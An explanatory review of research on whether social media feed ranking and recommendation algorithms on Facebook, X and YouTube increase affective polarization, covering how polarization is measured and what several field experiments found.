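# Do recommendation algorithms cause affective polarization? Evidence from content ranking and link recommendation

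## Affective polarization, recommendation algorithms and what it means for one to cause the other

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the opposing side. Most research on it concerns the United States, where Democrats and Republicans like each other much less than they did in the 1970s. Recommendation algorithms choose which posts social media users see and which accounts the platform suggests to them. Many researchers and commentators suspect that these algorithms make the dislike worse. Testing this requires first defining "polarization" and "cause", because both words have several meanings.

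### Dislike and disagreement

Political scientists long used "polarization" to mean opinion polarization, the distance between people's positions on issues such as taxes or immigration. *Affect, Not Ideology* (Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes, 2012) argued for defining it instead by social distance, or how willing people are to have members of the other group close to them. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed later research and concluded that people can dislike the other party without holding extreme opinions. In some settings the dislike grew while differences over policy shrank. The University of Arizona's voter project gives the example of two people who agree almost entirely on taxes or immigration but still think each other selfish or untrustworthy.

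The opposite case, in which opinions change but affective polarization does not, matters more for the study of algorithms. Imagine a Republican, Carol, who in July rates Republicans at 75 on a scale of warmth from 0 to 100 and Democrats at 30, and who thinks health care is the country's most pressing problem. By September she puts immigration and inflation first and has a lower opinion of the president of Ukraine, but she still rates the parties at 75 and 30. Something close to this happened among users of X (formerly Twitter) in the United States in the summer of 2023. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that turning on the ranked feed shifted opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, with no detectable change in affective polarization. The experiment therefore showed that X's algorithm changed political attitudes,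 but not that it increased affective polarization.

Ideological and affective polarization influence each other. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues cite experiments in which making a candidate look more liberal or more conservative changed how voters felt about the parties. An algorithm could in principle increase dislike by first pushing opinions apart, but that would need separate evidence.

Partisan identity is a person's attachment to a party, such as thinking of oneself as a Democrat or a Republican. People mostly acquire it young and rarely change it. Iyengar and colleagues treat affective polarization as an outgrowth of this identity, since dividing the world into "us" and "them" tends to make people warmer toward their own side and cooler toward the other. But these feelings can change while the identity stays the same. Someone can be a Democrat for forty years and go from feeling neutral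 about Republicans to feeling cold toward them.

Disliking the other party is different from supporting political violence. A low rating on a survey scale records an unfavorable view, which Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) warns against reading as hatred. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the feeds of American users of Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The changes slightly reduced affective polarization, but the study found no significant effect on support for partisan violence. Scholars disagree about how far affective polarization leads to violence or to contempt for democratic rules, so an effect on dislike does not establish an effect on either.

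### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually measure affective polarization with the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 degrees (warm). In the American National Election Study, the long-running academic survey that supplies most of the historical data, 50 means neither warm nor cold. Researchers subtract each person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own, then average this gap over everyone who has a party.

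Take two respondents. Ana, a Democrat, gives Democrats 80 and Republicans 20, a gap of 60 degrees. Ben, a Republican, gives Republicans 65 and Democrats 45, a gap of 20. For this electorate of two:

affective polarization = average of (own-party rating − other-party rating) = (60 + 20) / 2 = 40 degrees

Now suppose that Ana's party loses an election and she cools toward it, from 80 to 70, without changing her mind about Republicans. Her gap falls to 50 and the average to 35. Polarization has dropped by five degrees, even though nobody likes their opponents any better. *Election outcomes and affective polarization in the United States* (Phillips and Warner, 2026) examined surveys from 1996 to 2024 and found that the losing side drives the change in polarization after an election, by feeling less warmly toward its own party. When a study reports a smaller gap, both ratings therefore need to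 be checked. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, participants warmed to the other side and also cooled toward their own.

When there are more than two parties, *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) averages the differences between a voter's rating of her own party and her rating of each rival, weighting each rival by its number of supporters. Suppose a voter rates her own party at 80 degrees, a large rival at 20 and a small rival at 60. If the large rival has three times as many supporters as the small one, her gap is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20, or 50 degrees.

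Thermometer ratings depend on the survey's wording and on whether an interviewer asks the questions. The American National Election Study asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans" until 1982 and since then has asked about "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party", which may lead people to think of politicians and activists rather than neighbors. According to Good Authority, people who fill in the questionnaire themselves rate the other party about 6 to 8 degrees lower than people who answer an interviewer, presumably because people soften their answers when talking to an interviewer. These differences are a bigger problem for comparisons across decades than for experiments, where both groups answer the same question in the same way.

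Social distance questions instead ask how someone would feel about having a member of the other party as a friend, a neighbor or a relative by marriage. In 1960 only 4 to 5 percent of Americans said they would be upset if their child married someone from the other party. By 2010, according to the review by Iyengar and colleagues, a third of Democrats and half of Republicans said so. By 2024 the pollster YouGov found that majorities in both parties would be unhappy.

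Some of the dislike of the other party that the marriage question appears to measure is actually dislike of political talk. When researchers told respondents that the future in-law hardly cared about politics, opposition to the match fell sharply, and when they described a same-party in-law who talked about politics often, opposition rose. Iyengar and colleagues reply that this cannot explain why the answers changed over fifty years, unless people have come to want political agreement more, which would itself be a sign of affective polarization. Their reply seems right about the trend, but the level of opposition probably still overstates how many people would mind an ordinary, unpolitical supporter of the other party.

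One experiment that Iyengar and colleagues describe suggests that these survey answers correspond to how people behave. Participants chose which of two high-school students should receive a scholarship, and about 80 percent of Democrats and of Republicans chose the student from their own party. Even when the student from the other party had clearly better grades, the chance of a participant choosing that student never rose above 30 percent. Tests like this are hard to repeat on thousands of people across a platform, and the two feed experiments above relied on survey answers.

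Both also combined several answers into an index. Stray and colleagues combined the thermometer ratings with a question about being friends with people from the other party. Gauthier and colleagues put affective polarization and partisanship into one composite. Combining questions averages out some of the noise in any one answer, but an index has no natural unit, and two indexes with similar names may include different questions.

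### A yardstick of 0.6 degrees a year

The American trend helps show how large a change of one or two degrees is. Boxell and colleagues calculate that the average gap was 27.4 degrees in 1978 and 56.3 in 2020, and a linear trend through the surveys rises by 5.6 degrees a decade, or about 0.6 a year. Other researchers report lower levels. Iyengar and colleagues put the 1978 gap at 22.6 degrees, and much of the difference is probably because Boxell and colleagues leave out people who name a party only when the interviewer presses them. For this comparison, the slope matters more than the starting point. Nearly all of the widening came from colder ratings of the other party. Those ratings fell from 48 degrees in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024 in face-to-face and telephone interviews, according to Good Authority.

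On this yardstick, the 1.5-degree change that Stray and colleagues found on the thermometer equals about two and a half years of the trend. This compares only the sizes of the two changes and does not mean that widespread use of a browser extension would reverse two and a half years of the trend. The yardstick is also based on American data, and in six of the twelve rich countries that Boxell and colleagues examined, including Germany and Sweden, the gap narrowed over the same decades. The American gap was widening long before feeds were ranked (Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016), so ranking may have added to the trend but cannot have started it.

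### How a content ranker and a link recommender work

In content ranking, an algorithm selects and orders the posts or videos that a user sees. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes predicting engagement as the core of this process. In engagement-based ranking, each time a user opens the app, the algorithm gathers candidate posts, predicts how likely the user is to like, share, reply to or keep watching each one, combines the predictions into a score, and shows the posts in order of score. Facebook used a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube used expected watch time.

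X describes the same process in a 2026 version of its feed code documentation. The program draws candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a pool of posts by everyone else. A neural network then estimates the probability of each kind of engagement, and each post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* explains that reactions that suggest a user would reject a post have negative weights, but the documentation does not give their values.

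Those missing values can determine which post ranks first. Suppose a user has a 20 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. For a post that attacks the opposing party, the chances are 8 percent and 5 percent. If a like and a reply each count for 1, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21, the attack scores 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13, and the photo comes first. If a reply counts for 10, the photo scores 0.30, the attack scores 0.58, and the order reverses, even though the program has been given no information about politics.

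The standard alternative is the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. This baseline is not fully neutral, because its content depends entirely on whom the user follows and usually includes whatever those accounts reshare.

A link recommender suggests people or accounts to befriend or follow, often on the basis of structural similarity, which is how alike two users' positions in the network are. If two strangers have twelve friends in common, for example, the program suggests each to the other. An accepted suggestion changes the supply of posts for every later feed, including a chronological one, until the user undoes it, whereas a content ranker's decision lasts for one scroll through the feed. Content ranking can also affect whom users follow. In an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, users who were switched to X's ranked feed began to follow more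 conservative activists.

The suspicion that such systems divide people goes back largely to the internet activist Eli Pariser. His 2011 book *The Filter Bubble* predicted that personalization would leave people intellectually isolated and society fragmented. A filter bubble is a narrowed range of views produced by algorithmic personalization. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear views like their own, for whatever reason, so a family or village can be one without any software. Pariser worried about what people would fail to see, and connecting that to how they feel about their opponents requires a further argument.

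### Compared with what?

The claim that an algorithm causes affective polarization means that there would be less of it if something were different. The claim is vague until someone specifies what would be different, and researchers have compared the present situation with several alternatives.

In the simplest comparison, researchers assign some users to a ranked feed and others to a chronological one, wait several weeks, and compare the gaps between users' feelings toward their own side and the other side. The result shows whether ranking affects an individual user's feelings more than chronological order does on the platform as it stands.

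Switching a ranked feed off does not fully reverse switching it on, because users keep the accounts they started following while the ranking was on. On X in 2023, turning the ranking on shifted policy opinions, but turning it off did not shift them back. Gauthier and colleagues point to the newly followed accounts as a likely reason, though they allow that people who had already chosen the chronological feed may have differed from those who had kept the ranked one. Either way, finding no effect when long-time users leave a ranked feed does not establish that joining it had no effect.

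Researchers can also keep the ranking and change what it favors. Stray and colleagues tested five such designs, which on average reduced affective polarization. This shows that the contents of a feed can affect how people feel about the other party. It does not show that the platforms' existing ranking made those feelings worse than they would have been with no ranking. Similarly, adding fluoride to drinking water reduces tooth decay, but that does not mean the untreated water caused the decay.

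These answers can differ without contradicting each other. Suppose that only hostile posts widen the gap, and that 20 of every 100 posts are hostile in the ranked feed, 20 in the chronological feed and 5 in a redesigned one. Replacing the ranked feed with the chronological one would then have no effect, but replacing it with the redesigned one would help. Both results would be correct, although the first suggests that the algorithm does not cause polarization and the second suggests that, in some sense, it does.

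The largest comparison is between a whole platform with ranking and the same platform without it. An experiment on individuals can mislead here. If politicians have learned to write harsher posts because ranked feeds reward them, users with chronological feeds read those posts too, and would look like users with ranked feeds even though ranking had made matters worse for everyone. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot detect effects that pass between users or work through the people who write the posts. They expect, reasonably but without having measured it, that such effects would make a platform-wide redesign more powerful than their experiment suggests.

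The same difficulty is greater for link recommenders, because a new tie always involves at least two people. Researchers can compare suggesting friends of friends with making no suggestions, or with choosing suggestions in some other way, and there is no reason to expect both comparisons to give the same answer.

### Effect sizes and null results

Because studies use different questions and scales, researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome. In the American surveys of 1978, the gap between the parties had an SD of 26.7 degrees, so its growth of 28.9 degrees by 2020 equals 1.08 SD. An effect of 0.1 SD would then be about 2.7 degrees, or between four and five years of the American trend.

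Such conversions need some care. Stray and colleagues report a drop of 0.027 SD in their index and of about 1.5 degrees on the thermometer, yet 1.5 divided by 26.7 is about 0.056, roughly twice as much. These figures can both be correct, because the index also contains the friendship question and the spread of people's ratings may not have been the same in 2024 as in 1978.

Most of these experiments report an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not everyone complied. Suppose a new feed narrows the gap by 2 degrees for anyone who uses it, 85 of every 100 people assigned to it use it, and nobody in the other group does. The intention-to-treat effect is then 0.85 × 2, or 1.7 degrees. The 15 who didn't use the feed are still counted because they may well differ from the rest, perhaps in being more stubborn or more political,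 and without them the two groups would no longer be comparable. In the 2023 experiment on X, about 85 percent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, so noncompliance diluted the effect only modestly.

The last distinction is between evidence that an effect is close to zero and an estimate too imprecise to tell, since both can be reported as "no effect". Every estimate comes with a 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. When Gauthier and colleagues moved users from the ranked to the chronological feed, engagement with X fell by 0.06 SD, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.01. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. But it also includes a drop of 0.12 SD, about as large as the effects on opinion that the researchers treat as important, so the result is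 inconclusive and should not be reported as evidence that engagement stayed the same.

A precise null is an estimate near zero with an interval narrow enough to exclude any effect that would matter. Gauthier and colleagues describe their result for partisanship and affective polarization as a precise null. When users switched the ranking on, the composite measure changed by −0.004 SD, and the published figures imply an interval of very roughly −0.04 to 0.03. That interval easily excludes an effect of 0.1 SD but not an increase of 0.027 SD. Stray and colleagues later produced a decrease of that size, measured with a somewhat different index. Whether the null counts as precise therefore depends on the smallest effect one considers important, and the effects researchers do find in this field are very small.

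## Do algorithms surround people with their own side, and does that make them more hostile?

The filter-bubble argument claims that personalization narrows the political content people see to mostly their own side's, and that people who see less of the other side come to dislike it more. Both claims must be true for the argument to hold. If ranking hardly changes the mix of content, then people's reactions to a one-sided mix reveal little about ranking. Even if filter bubbles were everywhere, they wouldn't add to affective polarization unless a one-sided mix changed how people feel about the other side.

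### What the ranking removes and what people choose

Even without an algorithm, a feed can lean one way because similar people tend to form ties with each other, which is called homophily. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), tried to separate the effect of friends from the effects of ranking and clicking. All three worked for Facebook. From July 2014 to January 2015, they tracked 226,000 news stories among 10.1 million American users who stated their politics in their profiles. They scored each story by the average leaning of the people who shared it, so a story that mostly conservatives shared counted as cross-cutting for a liberal.

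If liberals had received their news from random users, about 45 percent of the stories would have been cross-cutting, compared with 24 percent of the stories their friends actually shared. Facebook's ranking then made liberals 8 percent less likely to see a cross-cutting story than a like-minded one, and they were 6 percent less likely to click on one they saw. For conservatives, the cross-cutting share fell from 40 percent among random users to 35 percent among friends. Ranking made them 5 percent less likely to see a cross-cutting story, and they were 17 percent less likely to click on one they saw.

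If a liberal's friends share 100 stories, 24 of them cross-cutting and the other 76 assumed to be friendly, an 8 percent cut in the cross-cutting stories leaves about 22. Their share of the feed drops from 24 percent to about 22.5 percent. The choice of friends had already lowered that share from 45 percent to 24 percent.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choice limited exposure more than the algorithm did. Their figures support this for conservatives, but for liberals the ranking removed slightly more than clicking did. The figures also clearly show that liberals' friends limited their exposure far more than either. Facebook's friend suggestions may have shaped some of those friendships. The sample is another weakness, because people who state their politics in a profile may not use Facebook like everyone else.

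In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) created automated Twitter accounts with no political preferences and had each start by following a different news source. They found no strong or consistent political bias in the American news feed, but what appeared in an account's feed depended heavily on which source it had followed first.

The largest audit of Facebook covers 208 million American users during the 2020 election. González-Bailón and colleagues, in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), compared the political news users could have seen with the news they saw and the news they engaged with. Segregation, the degree to which liberals and conservatives see different news, rose at each step. They also found a large group of news sources with an almost entirely conservative audience.

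In *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), Messing, who had worked on the 2014 data, disputed the part about ranking. He argued that the result depends on whether segregation is measured by website or by individual page. If liberals watched only liberal videos on YouTube and conservatives only conservative ones, the two groups would look alike when measured by website but would have no pages in common. He pointed out that in the page-level results, segregation was already high among the posts users could have seen, and ranking did not meaningfully change it.

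González-Bailón and Lazer replied that ranking did raise segregation in posts from friends and from pages, and among users with a strong interest in politics. In posts from Facebook groups, it greatly lowered segregation, which they could not explain. They added that the cluster of news with a uniformly right-wing audience grew after ranking, however it was counted. The two sides disagree less about the numbers than about whether to judge by the total or by the parts. The total seems more relevant to the filter-bubble premise, because users see a single feed that mixes all three sources, and the page-level change in segregation there was close to zero. But the growth of the right-wing cluster suggests that ranking had an effect on some conservatives that the average does not show.

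American Facebook feeds in 2020 leaned toward users' own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found that the median user got 50.4 percent of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups, 14.7 percent from cross-cutting ones, and the rest from sources in the middle. About one user in five got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. But political content made up only 6.9 percent of the median user's views, and news 6.7 percent.

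### When people agree to follow the other side

Audits of existing feeds can underestimate how much ranking hides opposing news. People who already follow an opposing outlet probably want to read it, so a ranking that responds to engagement is unlikely to hide it from them. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, addressed this problem with an experiment. In February and March 2018, he offered American Facebook users free subscriptions to up to four news pages, choosing at random whether the pages came from their own side or the other. A control group received no offer.

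Over the next two weeks, people with the friendly offer saw 64 more posts from the offered outlets than the control group did. People with the opposing offer saw only 31 more. Part of the difference arose because fewer people accepted. Levy reports that 59 percent took at least one friendly outlet and 48 percent at least one opposing outlet. To find out how much was due to the algorithm, he broke exposure into a product:

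posts seen = subscriptions × share of the feed per subscription × total posts viewed

As an invented example, suppose people offered outlets from their own side subscribe to 2, each outlet fills 1 percent of their feed, and they view 2,000 posts. They see 40 posts from the new outlets. People offered outlets from the opposing side subscribe to 1.5 on average, each fills 0.7 percent of their feed, and they view 1,900 posts, so they see about 20. If the algorithm had given opposing outlets the same 1 percent, they would have seen 28.5, so the algorithm accounts for about 8.5 posts of the 20-post gap. Raising subscriptions to 2 would add between 6 and 7 posts, and heavier use of Facebook would add 1. The rest of the gap comes from the three differences acting together.

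In the real data, Levy found that the algorithm was the strongest of the three forces. This is direct evidence of a filter bubble in the strict sense, since Facebook showed people less of the opposing news they had just agreed to receive. The algorithm ranked posts by signs of interest such as past clicks, which correlate with politics, so the result does not mean that it identified opposing views and suppressed them. Levy also found that the filtering grew slightly over time, which is consistent with the algorithm learning from what people ignored.

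In everyday use, there may be little opposing news for this filtering to remove. In the control group, the news in people's feeds leaned no further toward their own side than the outlets they had chosen to follow, so most of the sorting came from that choice. A fairer ranking would not help much if people follow only outlets on their own side. Levy measured the sorting with an isolation index, which takes the average share of conservatives in the audiences of the sites conservatives visit and subtracts the same figure for the sites liberals visit. If those shares were 60 and 40 percent, isolation would be 0.20. The actual figure was 0.14 for news sites people reached without Facebook, 0.18 for those reached through friends' posts, and 0.43 for those reached through pages they followed.

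### YouTube with and without the viewer

A different worry about YouTube is that its recommendations can lead viewers to channels they never chose to follow. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, studied this with viewing histories from an American desktop panel, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. In early 2023 they had four bots, each logged in to its own account, watch the same 60 videos from one real person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. For the next 60 videos, one bot continued with what the person had actually watched. The other three followed recommendations instead, with one choosing the top sidebar video, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

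The bots that followed the recommendations ended up with fewer partisan videos than the bot that copied the human viewer, the opposite of what we would expect if the recommender pushed people toward partisan content. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history. A further experiment with far-left viewers had similar results. The recommendations also did not become more or less partisan as the bots followed more of them.

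In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to watching what a moderate user watched. Far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

Haroon and colleagues, however, ran 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube's recommender steers right-wing users toward extreme content, according to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The two findings are compatible, because YouTube could recommend much more far-right content to a heavy far-right viewer than to an average viewer, but still less than he picks for himself. For example, far-right videos might make up 40 percent of what he watches now, but 20 percent if he followed the recommendations.

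The real viewers in this comparison also found some of their videos by clicking on recommendations, and years of earlier recommendations may have shaped their tastes. The experiment therefore compares following recommendations blindly with ordinary YouTube use, not with YouTube without a recommender. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also note that YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content, so their result can't show whether critics were right about the earlier version.

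The Facebook results also predate a change in what the feed shows. In 2014, the ranking could choose only from what a user's friends and followed pages shared. Since 2020, as González-Bailón and Lazer mention in their reply, Facebook has added posts that its algorithm selects from outside the user's network. The older estimates of how little ranking removes are therefore a poor guide to feeds that draw heavily on strangers' posts.

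### Does seeing less of the other side raise hostility?

The evidence that algorithms surround people with their own side is mixed. People's feeds lean that way mostly because of their own ties, and ranking adds modestly to the lean. Even a modest addition could matter if seeing mostly their own side makes people more hostile.

One well-known experiment seems to point the opposite way. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, and paid $11 to those who followed a bot, according to the online magazine Inverse. For a month, the bot retweeted 24 messages a day from prominent people with opposing politics. Participants did not know in advance which side the messages would come from. The experiment began in October 2017, according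 to the Massachusetts radio station CAI, and afterward the Republicans held markedly more conservative views. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

Bail and colleagues measured opinion polarization, using a seven-point scale of liberal and conservative opinions about social policy. People often cite their result as proof that exposing people to opposing views backfires, but the study did not measure how participants felt toward the other party. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) treats this result as conflicting with Levy's, but the two cannot conflict on hostility because only Levy measured it.

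About two months after offering the subscriptions, Levy surveyed 17,635 of his participants again. His index of affective polarization combined the feeling thermometer with four other questions, including how hard respondents found it to see things from each party's point of view and how they would feel if a child married someone from the other party. People offered the opposing subscriptions scored 0.03 SD lower than people offered the friendly ones. On the thermometer alone, the gap between their ratings of the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller, about as much as that gap grows in a year in the United States. Among those who took up the subscriptions, the estimated reductions were 0.06 SD on the index and 0.96 degrees on the thermometer. The thermometer result is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

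Levy also found no effect on political opinions, unlike Bail, but the two treatments were very different. Levy points out that Bail's participants received money to keep following the bot, turned off Twitter's ranking so that they would see its tweets, and answered weekly questions to prove that they had. Levy's own participants could ignore an outlet or unsubscribe at any time. A conservative who can't stand MSNBC would decline it, whereas payment might keep her reading until she was angry. Politicians and pundits may also irritate people more than news outlets do.

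The fall in hostility came mainly from warmer feelings toward the opposing party. Participants did not learn noticeably more facts or come to see the other party as less extreme. Levy suggests that they learned some of the other side's reasons and so found its positions easier to understand, without adopting them. This would fit the index, where answers to the question about seeing the other side's point of view changed most, but he did not test the explanation directly.

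Fewer than half of the original participants answered the second survey, and those in the control group were more likely to answer than those who had received an offer. The two groups with offers answered at equal rates, so comparing them with each other is reasonably safe, but comparing either with the control group is less so. Most of the difference in hostility between the two offer groups appears to come from the opposing outlets lowering it, but when Levy adjusted for the uneven response rates, he could no longer rule out that those outlets had no effect.

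### Why taking away friendly posts did nothing

Nyhan and colleagues tested the premise by reducing how much people saw from their own side. They worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, which had no veto over the results. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, Facebook ranked all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of about half of the 23,377 American participants. Such content made up 36.2 percent of their feeds, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group, a reduction of about a third.

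After the election, Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on affective polarization or on seven other attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The treatment worked as intended, since participants saw fewer like-minded posts and slightly less uncivil language. They engaged with the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate than before, but there was no sign that they made up for the loss by reading more like-minded outlets elsewhere.

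Levy found a small fall in hostility and Nyhan found none, probably mostly because of what replaced the like-minded posts removed in Nyhan's study. The average participant saw about 143 like-minded items a day in the control group and about 92 in the treatment group. The shares that Nyhan and colleagues report imply that the treatment raised cross-cutting items only from about 55 a day to 71, while items from sources in the middle rose from about 68 to 92. Much of the removed material, and much of what replaced it, was not political, such as holiday photos.

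If about 7 percent of the 16 extra cross-cutting items were political, participants gained roughly one political cross-cutting item a day, or 15 in two weeks. Levy's participants gained 31 posts in two weeks from opposing news outlets such as Fox News or *The New York Times*, counting only what they saw on a computer. That is perhaps twice as many, but the kind of post seems to matter more. A news outlet explains day after day what the other side cares about and why, which a neighbor's political post may not do. If people dislike their opponents less once they understand their reasons, adding opposing news should reduce hostility, and removing like-minded posts should do little.

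The comparison groups also differed. Levy compared people who received news from the other side with people who received extra news from their own side, so his estimate includes any effect of pushing the second group further toward its own side. Nyhan's control group kept its existing feed. Levy's participants also chose their new subscriptions, so the effect came from people willing to hear from the other side. Timing may also have mattered, since attitudes toward the parties are probably harder to shift in the last weeks of a presidential campaign than in an ordinary spring.

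It is harder to tell whether chance or imprecision explains the difference between the two experiments. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than about 0.1 SD in either direction for affective polarization and six of the other outcomes. Levy's effect of 0.03 SD is well within that range, so by this measure the two results are consistent. But Nyhan and colleagues also report that their sample could reliably detect effects on affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD. If so, they would probably have detected an effect as large as Levy's, and the difference in results has to come from the treatments.

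Neither experiment made an ordinary feed more one-sided, which is what the filter-bubble argument describes. Nyhan and colleagues avoided this for ethical reasons, and acknowledge that adding like-minded content might raise hostility more than removing it lowers it.

### How much could the feed account for?

Levy's data allow a rough estimate of how much the partisan balance of people's feeds affects their hostility toward the other side. Among participants whose feeds he could observe, each additional percentage point of opposing news, as a share of all partisan news in the feed, reduced the thermometer gap by about 0.12 degrees. That share was 17 percent in the control group. Levy estimates that raising it to 50 percent would narrow the gap by 3.94 degrees, which is more than the gap grows in six years at the American trend.

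But hardly anyone reads evenly balanced news, with or without Facebook. When the same people visited news sites by other routes, 19 percent of their partisan news came from the other side. A feed that matched this would narrow the gap by only about 0.24 degrees, or 0.62 using a second measure of slant. By this comparison, which is more relevant to the claim that the feed causes polarization, Facebook accounts for between five months and one year of the trend. Ranking is responsible for only part of that, because the feed also reflects which pages people followed. The calculation assumes that every percentage point of news from the other side has the same effect, and it ignores any influence on people outside the experiment, so the true figure could be well above or below this range.

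### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Experiments on video recommendations test this more directly, because researchers can alter the algorithm itself. Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations. They recruited 8,883 Americans across four experiments. The first, begun in June 2021, used videos about gun control. The second and third, from April 2022, used videos about the minimum wage.

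In these three experiments, each participant began with an assigned video and then chose up to four more from sets of recommendations. For half of the participants, three of the four recommendations in each set took the same side as the last video and one took the opposite side. For the other half, two took each side. Participants with strong views always started with a video on their own side, and moderates started with one on a randomly chosen side.

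The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among liberals, the share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points, and among conservatives it fell by 12. Policy opinions barely moved. Only two comparisons showed a significant effect, both in the third experiment. Conservatives shifted 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video shifted 0.05. Effects on affective polarization were indistinguishable from zero.

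A fourth experiment, in May 2024, tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommenders radicalize people by showing them increasingly extreme content. Liu and colleagues assigned 1,032 people to fixed sequences of minimum-wage videos, with no choice of what to watch. Some sequences stayed equally extreme throughout, while others became more extreme. The increase in extremity made no difference to people's opinions.

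Liu and colleagues argue that their experiments could have detected an effect, because moderates' policy opinions shifted depending on whether they started with a liberal or a conservative video. This check is useful, but it covers only policy opinions. The starting video did not detectably change affective polarization either. The experiments therefore do not show that any video on the site could have changed people's feelings about the parties, so their null result on hostility is weaker evidence than their null result on opinions.

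### Short exposure and small groups

One standard criticism of these experiments is that polarization builds up over years, while participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the imitation YouTube. Liu and colleagues answer that this is long for persuasion research. In a decade of comparable experiments published in the journal *PNAS*, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and some exposures of about a minute changed opinions on immigration and welfare. If slanted recommendations had a strong immediate effect, it should have appeared within 23 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out effects that build up slowly.

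The Facebook experiments ran longer, two months in Levy's case and three in Nyhan's. They rule out large effects that appear within that time, but they can't undo earlier exposure. Someone who joined Facebook in 2008 had been seeing like-minded posts for twelve years when Nyhan and colleagues changed her feed, and three months of seeing fewer might not reverse the effect of those years. As a partial check, Nyhan and colleagues compared users by age and by how long they had been on Facebook, and found no difference in the effect. If years of exposure had made people harder to shift, newer users should have responded more.

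The other reply is that averages hide effects on a vulnerable few. Nyhan and colleagues ran 272 subgroup tests on their main outcomes, dividing people by traits such as political leaning, extremity, digital literacy and how one-sided their feeds had been. None was significant after correction for the number of tests. A large effect on everyone with a very one-sided feed, for example, is therefore unlikely. That group is also large. About a fifth of the 231 million Americans using Facebook each month in late 2020, or nearly 48 million people, got more than three quarters of their content from their own side.

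Studies could miss a much smaller group entirely. Suppose one user in a hundred becomes 20 degrees more hostile and nobody else changes. The average moves by 0.2 degrees, about a third of the effect that Levy could barely detect on the thermometer with more than 17,000 people. Even if researchers knew in advance who these users were, they would have few of them to compare. One percent of Nyhan's sample is about 234 people, or 117 in each group. If thermometer gaps varied as much as they did in 1978, a comparison of that size would reliably detect only effects of about 10 degrees or more. Hosseinmardi and colleagues dealt with the same scarcity by oversampling heavy far-right viewers, whose histories made up about 1 percent of the total. They could do so only because they used bots to watch the videos, which meant they could not measure feelings about the other party.

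## Do feeds ranked for engagement favour hostile political posts?

Even a politically balanced feed could make people dislike the other side if enough of its posts were hostile. A Democrat might see contempt for Republicans in posts from her own side and contempt for Democrats in posts from the other. The main rival to the filter-bubble argument is that posts attacking the other side get more engagement than calmer ones, that engagement-based ranking therefore moves them up the feed, and that reading them makes people more hostile. There is fairly good evidence that Twitter's ranking promoted such posts in 2023. Whether reading them changes how people feel about the other side is a separate question that requires different experiments.

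### How replies can lift a hostile post

In the earlier example, a post attacking the opposing party overtook a friend's holiday photo once a reply counted ten times as much as a like. The user had a 20 percent chance of liking the photo and a 1 percent chance of replying to it, against 8 and 5 percent for the attack. If a like counts for 1 point and a reply for w points, the scores are:

photo = 0.20 + 0.01w

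attack = 0.08 + 0.05w

The scores are equal when w is 3, so the attack ranks first at any higher weight on replies. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside reading of the code X released in August 2026, a predicted reply weighed ten times as much as a predicted like.

Penalties can reverse the order again. Mick calculates in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December 2026 a predicted click on "not interested" lowered a post's score by as much as 79 likes would raise it. With that penalty, and with replies weighted ten times as heavily as likes, the attack would lose its lead if the user were just 0.4 percentage points more likely to click "not interested" on it than on the photo.

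The weights alone therefore cannot show whether a platform promotes attacks. That also depends on the probabilities, which come from models trained on users' past behavior. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* explains that Twitter kept those models private when it published its formula in 2023. Without them, outsiders could not run the ranking, so they had to look at which posts attracted engagement and which appeared in people's feeds.

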